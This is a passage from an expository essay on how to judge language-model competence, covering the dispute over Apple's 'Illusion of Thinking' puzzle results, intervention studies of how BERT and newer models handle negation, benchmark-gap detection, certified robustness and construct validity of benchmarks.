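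This is a good reason not to assume that a model that passes a grammar test has a human-like grammar. It matters less if competence means handling the full range of inputs by any method. Engineers can test whether an aeroplane flies safely in a storm without asking whether it flies like a bird. Millière and Rathkopf consider it a bias to deny that a model's methods are genuinely competent just because they differ from a person's.

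### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported failures that many people took to show a basic limit of AI reasoning. It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present.

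The models had to list every move without using tools, and a program checked the lists. Accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to write out less reasoning, even though most were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for two of the puzzles did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the result as evidence that even the latest reasoning models could not reliably reason beyond their training data.

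*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised several objections to the tests the same month. The most damaging was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The original study included such puzzles and scored every attempt as a failure. Lawsen also pointed out that the instructions for a block-stacking puzzle asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, although the scoring program accepted any valid one.

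The objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that rate, a 64,000-token output limit fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Yet most of the models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, far below that limit. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, and quotes a reply that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

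Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They were very accurate, although there were only a few trials. This shows that they could produce the method. However, the program is a textbook exercise that they may have memorised, and writing it is a different task from carrying out the moves.

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They defended their other results by noting that on the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the models typically went wrong after about 40. That is too early for a shortage of space or a decision to be brief to explain the mistake. Random word choice was not the main cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with its usual randomness, but its accuracy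 collapsed at that size without it.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) retested two of the Apple study's puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, a much smaller puzzle with very few valid solutions. It also had little trouble with boats for two, although the Apple study's models had failed on such puzzles at three pairs. Those failures were real, but they did not reflect a limit of all reasoning models.

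On the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, so output length could not cause failures. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. They inferred that the larger puzzles were too complex for the model, but small, occasional mistakes could produce the same result. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. If the model attempts each move three times and takes the majority answer, it makes a wrong move only about 0.03% of the time.

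| Disks | Moves | Perfect solution, one attempt per move | Perfect solution, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 93% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 74% |

The first percentage column looks like a collapse of reasoning, although the model is equally good at every move. In a more recent study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found that accuracy dropped sharply as the puzzles grew. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, and that an abrupt drop points to superficial pattern matching. But their own paper gives the same formula for compounding errors, which predicts an abrupt drop whether a model reasons or matches patterns.

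Real errors are not fully independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three models an explicit rule for every Hanoi move, so there was nothing to plan, and accuracy still collapsed on long sequences. Independent errors did not fit their results well. They proposed instead that small inaccuracies build up as a model processes a long text, until the total crosses a threshold and the output is wrong. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task c, a noise rate r, and the number q of independent directions in which the output can go wrong. When q = 2, it simplifies to

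accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. The general formula fitted most of the results on eight tasks, though it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The fit supports the idea that noise accumulates but doesn't prove it, since other causes could produce a similar curve.

If slips are the problem, catching them should help, and it does on the Tower of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the puzzle into single moves. It solved the 20-disk version, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

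The same approach works less well on Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, in which two rows of pieces have to change places. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on large puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting cannot correct a mistake that a model makes consistently. o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces on each side in 76% of runs when it was asked to predict eight moves ahead on the difficult steps and its predictions were combined. Without looking ahead, it failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces on each side. The difficult moves varied from model to model, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

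Newer models still have trouble with long tasks when they work unaided. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on a different reasoning task, the accuracy of Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 held up over many steps when they could run code, but not when they couldn't. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools on purpose, and compare this to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand. Excluding tools is sensible for finding out what a model can do unaided, but the results are a poor basis for predicting how a system that can run code will perform.

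The corrected Apple results show that the tested models could not reliably list the moves for larger puzzles in a single reply without tools. That was a good reason not to use them that way, whatever the cause. But researchers could not tell from the scores alone whether the models lacked a method, made mistakes while carrying it out, or got stuck on particular moves. To begin to tell these causes apart, they had to change the conditions and test again.

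## What could count as evidence of competence

Dijkstra advised programmers to look inside a mechanism instead of only testing it, and programmers can structure a program to make it easier to prove correct. Nobody designs the inside of a language model this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's answers, so researchers who want to use its structure as evidence first have to discover what that structure is.

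### Swapping a model's internal states

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) examined BERT's internal representations for a rule about negation. They wrote 2,678 NLI items in which the premise and hypothesis differ by one word. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. If "not" is removed from both sentences, the second implies the first.

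After training on SNLI, BERT got 94.4% of the items without a negation right, but only 2.2% of those with one. Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned it on some of the negated items and tested it on others in which different words were replaced. It scored 90.0% on these, and its SNLI score barely changed. Memorising word pairs can't explain this result, but Geiger and colleagues still considered it weak evidence that BERT had learned the general rule, because passing such a test doesn't show that a model has any particular internal structure.

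They wrote the rule as a short program. It works out whether the changed word becomes more general or more specific, reverses the result if the sentences contain "not", and gives the answer. If BERT works this way, some internal state should store the result of the first step, and the answer should depend on that state. Their test for this, an "interchange intervention", goes as follows:

1. Choose a place in the network. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers at each of its 12 layers, and the researchers considered 36 such places.
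2. Give the model a first item, such as a negated one in which "tree" becomes "elm". The right answer is "implied".
3. Give it a second item, in which "pug" becomes "dog", and record the numbers at the chosen place.
4. Run the first item again, but overwrite the numbers at that place with the recorded ones.
5. Compare the new answer with the program's prediction. The swap should make the model treat the change as one from specific to general. With "not" in the sentence, the answer should therefore become "neutral".

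If both items involve the same kind of change, the swap should leave the answer alone.

Geiger and colleagues also tried a simpler method called probing, in which they trained a small classifier to predict the word relation from the model's internal state. Probing succeeded almost everywhere they looked, but a model can contain information without using it. A swap tests whether the model's answer depends on that information.

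They chose the most promising place and made about seven million swaps there, one for every pairing of items. Then they searched for groups of items within which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest group had 98 items, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. If the swaps had affected the answers at random, a group of more than 20 items would have been extremely unlikely.

BERT therefore seems to follow the rule on 98 items, but these make up less than 4% of the set and cover only 13 of the 69 more specific words that the researchers used. BERT may follow the rule more widely, since it could store the relation in different places for different sentences, and the researchers searched only one place thoroughly. But the 90.0% score alone would have suggested a much more general rule than they could confirm.

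### A rule for negation in newer models

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, used a more precise kind of swap on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They proposed that the models first check whether a statement and a claim describe the same event, and then whether both affirm it or both deny it. "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but leaves "John visited PlaceB" undecided. The rule can be written as

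r = m × p₁ × p₂

where m is 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't, and p₁ and p₂ are +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one. The answer is "true" if r is 1, "false" if it is −1 and "unknown" if it is 0.

Doan and colleagues trained a procedure to find the part of an internal state that carries one variable, then swapped that part instead of the whole state. When they swapped the part for agreement (p₁ × p₂) between prompts with matching events, the answers changed as predicted more than 99% of the time. When they swapped the part for m at the end of the claim, the answers changed as predicted 88% to 91% of the time. Swapping the part for agreement also worked with other ways of expressing negation, such as "failed to", although they had trained the procedure only on "did not".

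They then took prompts whose events did not match and changed both parts at once to try to turn the answer from "unknown" to "true" or "false". This worked in 63% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model and the answer, while changing only one part worked in at most 12.5%. The two parts therefore seem to work together, as the rule requires.

One result did not fit the rule, which implies that the agreement value means the same thing whether or not the events match. The researchers copied this value from prompts with unmatched events into prompts with matched ones. Copying the opposite value reversed the answer more than 99% of the time, as predicted. But copying the same value, which should have changed nothing, preserved the answer in at most 13.5% of cases, so the copied material usually changed the answer whichever value it was supposed to carry.

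Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found a representation of agreement that works in every context. Even when the events match, they can't tell whether they have found a representation of agreement or only the model's decision between "true" and "false". If it is only the decision, the successful swaps show much less about how the model reached it.

The proposed rule also doesn't fully account for negation. Under the rule, "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA" count as different events, so the answer is "unknown", when it should be "false". Proving that a model follows this rule perfectly would therefore also prove that it gets such sentences wrong. Evidence about a model's method supports competence only to the extent that the method is correct.

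### Competing mechanisms and doubtful explanations

A model may contain both a sound method and a shortcut. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports this for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models' middle layers combine "not" with the concept that follows it and pass the result to the position where the answer will appear. But in later layers, some attention modules, which move information between words, promote the answer that would be right without the "not". Disabling attention modules in the late layers greatly improved accuracy on negated prompts.

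The models' wrong answers therefore did not show that they lacked a way to process negation. Their right answers are ambiguous too, because a right answer shows only that the shortcut did not prevail on that prompt, and the shortcut might prevail on the next one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) points out that these experiments used a limited family of prompt templates. That later study covers more subjects and more forms of negation, and it found that components which support the original answer pay less attention to that answer when the prompt contains a negation.

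Researchers may also find a rule that the model does not use. To compare a network with an algorithm, they must map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that a sufficiently complex mapping can align nearly any network with any algorithm. In its experiments, such mappings achieved almost perfect alignment even with networks that could not do the task, because the mappings were powerful enough to produce the match themselves.

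Simple linear mappings, like the one Doan and colleagues used, are less open to this objection. In the same experiments, linear mappings came close to perfect alignment only with the fully trained network. Doan and colleagues also tested their mapping on inputs not used to fit it, which makes a spurious match less likely. But a linear mapping can miss a rule that the network stores in a more complicated way.

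*Parasite Features* (2026) gives a strict definition under which a network matches an algorithm only if the swaps have the predicted effect for every pair of inputs. Researchers can try only a sample of the possible pairs, so successful swaps, like passed tests, don't guarantee the results for untried cases. They are still better evidence than a high test score alone, because many shortcuts give right answers, but far fewer would also make the answers change in the predicted way when someone alters the model's internal state.

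### Using a model's features to find gaps in tests

Evidence from inside a model can also show what a test leaves out. In the Bayesian example, the evaluator's main difficulty was the shortcut nobody had thought of. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) uses a list of topics taken from inside a model instead of relying on what a test designer can think of.

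They get the list from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal states down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Software gives each feature a label, such as "Mathematical addition operator in calculations". For each benchmark, Bohacek and colleagues measure how strongly its items activate each feature. They also calculate the model's performance on a feature as a weighted average:

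performance = Σ(mᵢ × sᵢ) / Σsᵢ

where mᵢ is the model's score on item i and sᵢ is how strongly that item activates the feature. Suppose a benchmark has two items, and the model gets the first right and the second wrong. If the feature's activation is 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second, the model's performance on that feature is 0.2.

The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks, using a dictionary of more than 45,000 features. They found 314 features that were effectively absent from the whole collection, including ones for explaining the assistant's own limitations and for regulatory compliance. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the features. Most of these gaps are harmless, since an arithmetic test doesn't have to cover football. The researchers therefore used another language model to pick out the gaps that seemed relevant. For example,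 the reasoning benchmark AGI Eval had no items that activated the feature "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

Some of the findings are easy to check. In a separate analysis with another model, compilation and computer security were among the least covered topics in SWE-Bench, a test of software repair. This fits the benchmark's sources, since none of the twelve software projects that supply its problems is a compiler or a security tool.

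The performance figures are harder to interpret. A low figure may mean that the model is weak on a topic, or only that the topic comes up in difficult questions. The labels can also mislead. One of Llama's apparent weaknesses was "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision", although the model handles only text. The feature had been activated by items that mentioned photo editing.

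The method also can't detect a gap for a concept the model does not represent at all, and the model may be weakest on those concepts. A different model's dictionary produced similar themes but not the same individual features. The results are useful for deciding what to test next, but a benchmark with no detected gaps could still have serious ones.

### Proof for a limited set of changes

Researchers can prove that some kinds of change to an input will not alter a model's answer. Suppose a simple program adds up a weight for each word in a film review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. In "a great film with a slow start", the weights are 2.0 for "great", 0.1 for "film", −0.6 for "slow" and zero for the rest. The allowed replacements are "good" (1.1) for "great", "movie" (−0.1) for "film" and "sluggish" (−0.9) for "slow". The lowest possible total is 1.1 − 0.1 − 0.9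 = 0.1, so the program will call all eight versions positive, and researchers don't need to test each one.

The proof saves much more work on longer texts. If each of 20 words has four possible replacements, there are 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. The proof needs only the lowest weight for each word to cover them all.

In a method called interval bound propagation, researchers work through a neural network layer by layer, calculating a range for each number inside it that is wide enough to cover every version of the text the allowed replacements can produce. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is higher than the highest possible score for any other, no combination of those replacements can change the answer. In 2019 Jia and Liang, who had built the adversarial version of SQuAD, worked with two colleagues to train language models for which such proofs often succeed.

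A model's certified accuracy is the share of test items that it gets right and for which the proof succeeds. If a model gets 90 of 100 reviews right and the proof succeeds for 70 of those, its certified accuracy is 70%. Contrast consistency is an upper bound on how often a model is right throughout an item's neighbourhood. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, as long as the neighbourhood contains only the allowed replacements and none of them changes the right answer.

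A successful proof settles the question for that item, but a failed one may mean only that the calculated ranges were too wide. This is the reverse of a challenge set, where a failure is more conclusive than a pass. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, which makes the method hard to apply to large models.

Certified accuracy covers only the changes on the list. The program that adds up word weights cannot distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor", however many word replacements it can withstand. A proof about one review also does not cover the next. Within these limits, certified accuracy provides the kind of guarantee that Dijkstra wanted, which no challenge set can provide.

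### Success on invented languages

Success on a task unlike anything in the training data is harder to attribute to memory or familiar word patterns. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) used invented languages to test the view that language models only reproduce surface patterns in text. People often associate this strong claim with the phrase "stochastic parrot", but the study was not testing the 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others that the phrase comes from.

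The prompts described each language's rules in English and gave no examples of correct output. GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without extended reasoning each answered 50 times per task. The tasks fell into three groups, each designed to rule out a different shortcut.

| Task | Shortcut it is meant to exclude | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a story in a language made of rare letter pairs, such as "qw" | Repeating whatever appears in the prompt | Four of the five used the pairs far more when told to write in the language than when they only saw them listed |
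| Add an irrelevant verb to each verb and mark it with "-qw" | Choosing words that usually occur together | All five chose less closely related verbs when told that the verbs should be unrelated |
| Translate sentences using about 15 or more rules at once | Producing text that merely looks like an invented language | Some translations matched the answer key exactly |

In the story task, when GPT-4o had to write in the new language, about 57% of the letter pairs in its typical output came from the list. When the prompt contained the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, the figure was 0.2%. This difference is good evidence against simple repetition. But the two prompts also differed in other ways, and a model could do well by copying from the list whenever the prompt asks for text in that language. Such copying depends on the instruction but doesn't require much knowledge of languages.

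The verb task provides more indirect evidence. To follow the instruction, a model must use how closely two words are related in meaning, rather than just produce the verb that would normally come next. Zimmerman and colleagues reasonably count this as a form of abstraction. It could still depend on word associations learned from ordinary text, and they accept that abstractions can arise from such statistics.

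The exact translations are the strongest result. In the harder translation task, the correct output shared no characters with the prompt, so copying could not produce it. The models also had to preserve relationships such as tense, possession and kinship. To check for memorisation, the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. The models had therefore probably not seen the tasks before, though the search did not cover all of every model's training data.

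They also used a much weaker comparison, counting translations as evidence of rule-following if the translations were closer to the answer key than random strings were. On the easier task, a model could pass this test by applying one or two of the rules or copying a few suitable fragments.

Zimmerman and colleagues are arguing against the claim that models can never go beyond surface patterns, so a few exact translations are enough for their argument. But those translations don't show that a model can reliably follow unfamiliar rules. On the harder translation task, Qwen with extended reasoning had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65, on a scale where 1 is best. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and OLMo's and Llama's were zero. Stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

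Other evidence is less favourable to the models. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether models could infer the rules of simple, randomly generated artificial languages from examples. When asked to complete a sequence, models including GPT-5 generally did worse than a simple program that predicts the next symbol from the few before it. Unreadable answers did not count against the models, so formatting errors can't explain the result.

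The two studies are compatible because following a described rule is different from inferring one from examples. Randomly generated problems, unlike tasks designed by hand, come from a defined population, so a score on them estimates how well a model would do on other problems from the same source.

Zimmerman and colleagues also take their results as evidence that many ordinary benchmarks do not measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. OLMo had scored 87.6% on GSM8K but showed no measurable success on the harder translation task. This comparison is not good evidence for their claim, because someone can solve school arithmetic problems without being able to apply 17 strange rules of spelling and grammar at once. Judging whether a benchmark measures the right ability requires more direct evidence.

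### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to test things they cannot observe directly, such as personality, and they call how well a test measures what it is meant to measure its "construct validity". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445. Nearly every paper reviewed had a weakness in at least one area.

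Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
2. Measure only that ability. About 21% required a structured output format, which can be difficult in itself.
3. Choose representative items. About 12% relied entirely on items that were easy to obtain, and another 27% did so in part.
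4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data. About 43% took items from existing benchmarks.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some items secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models. Only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether they come from the intended ability or something else.
8. Justify the test's validity. Only 53% offered any evidence for it.

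These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of these conferences.

Bean and colleagues illustrate the recommendations with GSM8K. Its creators defined its subject clearly and wrote new problems for it, but it has no secret items, and contamination has probably raised scores. Solving the problems takes reading comprehension, arithmetic and reasoning, and a single score does not separate them. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics problems, but that people should be more careful about using it to support claims about "logical reasoning".

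A narrower claim needs less support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar point, that each use of a benchmark score depends on different assumptions, which researchers have to state and defend. Its three cases are measuring progress in computer vision, evaluating weather forecasts, and finding out how predictable events in people's lives are.

The recommendations would prevent many, but not all, of the failures in earlier experiments. The numerical stress test, for example, had a definite subject, balanced labels and human checks, yet a program could still pass it without comparing any numbers.

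### Estimating an ability from many tests

Researchers can look for an ability that explains results across many benchmarks, instead of trying to perfect one. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that account for patterns in many scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that this method must be changed to work for language models. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the main "ability" the analysis finds is often just a proxy for model size.

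Computer scientists use scaling laws as an alternative, predicting a model's performance from its size. But this approach ignores measurement error, so it treats the flaws of particular benchmarks as part of the ability. Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", where size influences a set of abilities, and the abilities influence the benchmark scores, which also contain error.

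Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large collection of benchmark scores. After allowing for complexity, the new kind fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it did not produce a dominant factor that merely reflected the language models' size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did. That is evidence that the estimated abilities are more than a summary of the scores used to calculate them.

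Kearns suggests that many imperfect benchmarks can together give a better estimate of an ability, through the law of large numbers. This works when their errors are independent. If ten benchmarks each have a typical random error of five points, the error of their average is only about 1.6 points. But if contamination or a common shortcut raises all ten scores by five points, the average rises by five points too. A statistical model can't distinguish a shortcut from an ability if both raise the same scores in the same way.

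Researchers can check that a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Challenge sets could be useful for such checks because they can include items on which a suspected shortcut and the ability it imitates should produce different answers.

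### What rankings are good for

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) sets out the usual criticisms: benchmarks encourage narrow research and gaming, models exploit artifacts, and scores distort what models can do, especially in comparisons with people.

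Yet benchmarks have also driven real progress. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a test of image classification, and set off the current boom in deep learning. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' account of Hardt's book, benchmarks could drive this progress because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than scores do. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy material from the web that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets.

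On this view, a benchmark is scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, and much of the criticism applies to people who read the scores as measures of ability. Ranking models is a sensible way to use an imperfect test, but the ranking can change on a challenge set. SPINN had the lowest MultiNLI score of the four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, but it outscored two of the others on all three groups of HANS items where the shortcuts fail. The 100 versions of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues trained also ranked differently on the two tests, though they were nearly tied on MultiNLI, whereas the ImageNet models had different designs.

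Even a reliable ranking shows only how models compare with each other. BERT scored highest on MultiNLI among the four models McCoy et al. tested, but it still failed most of the HANS items where the correct answer was non-entailment.
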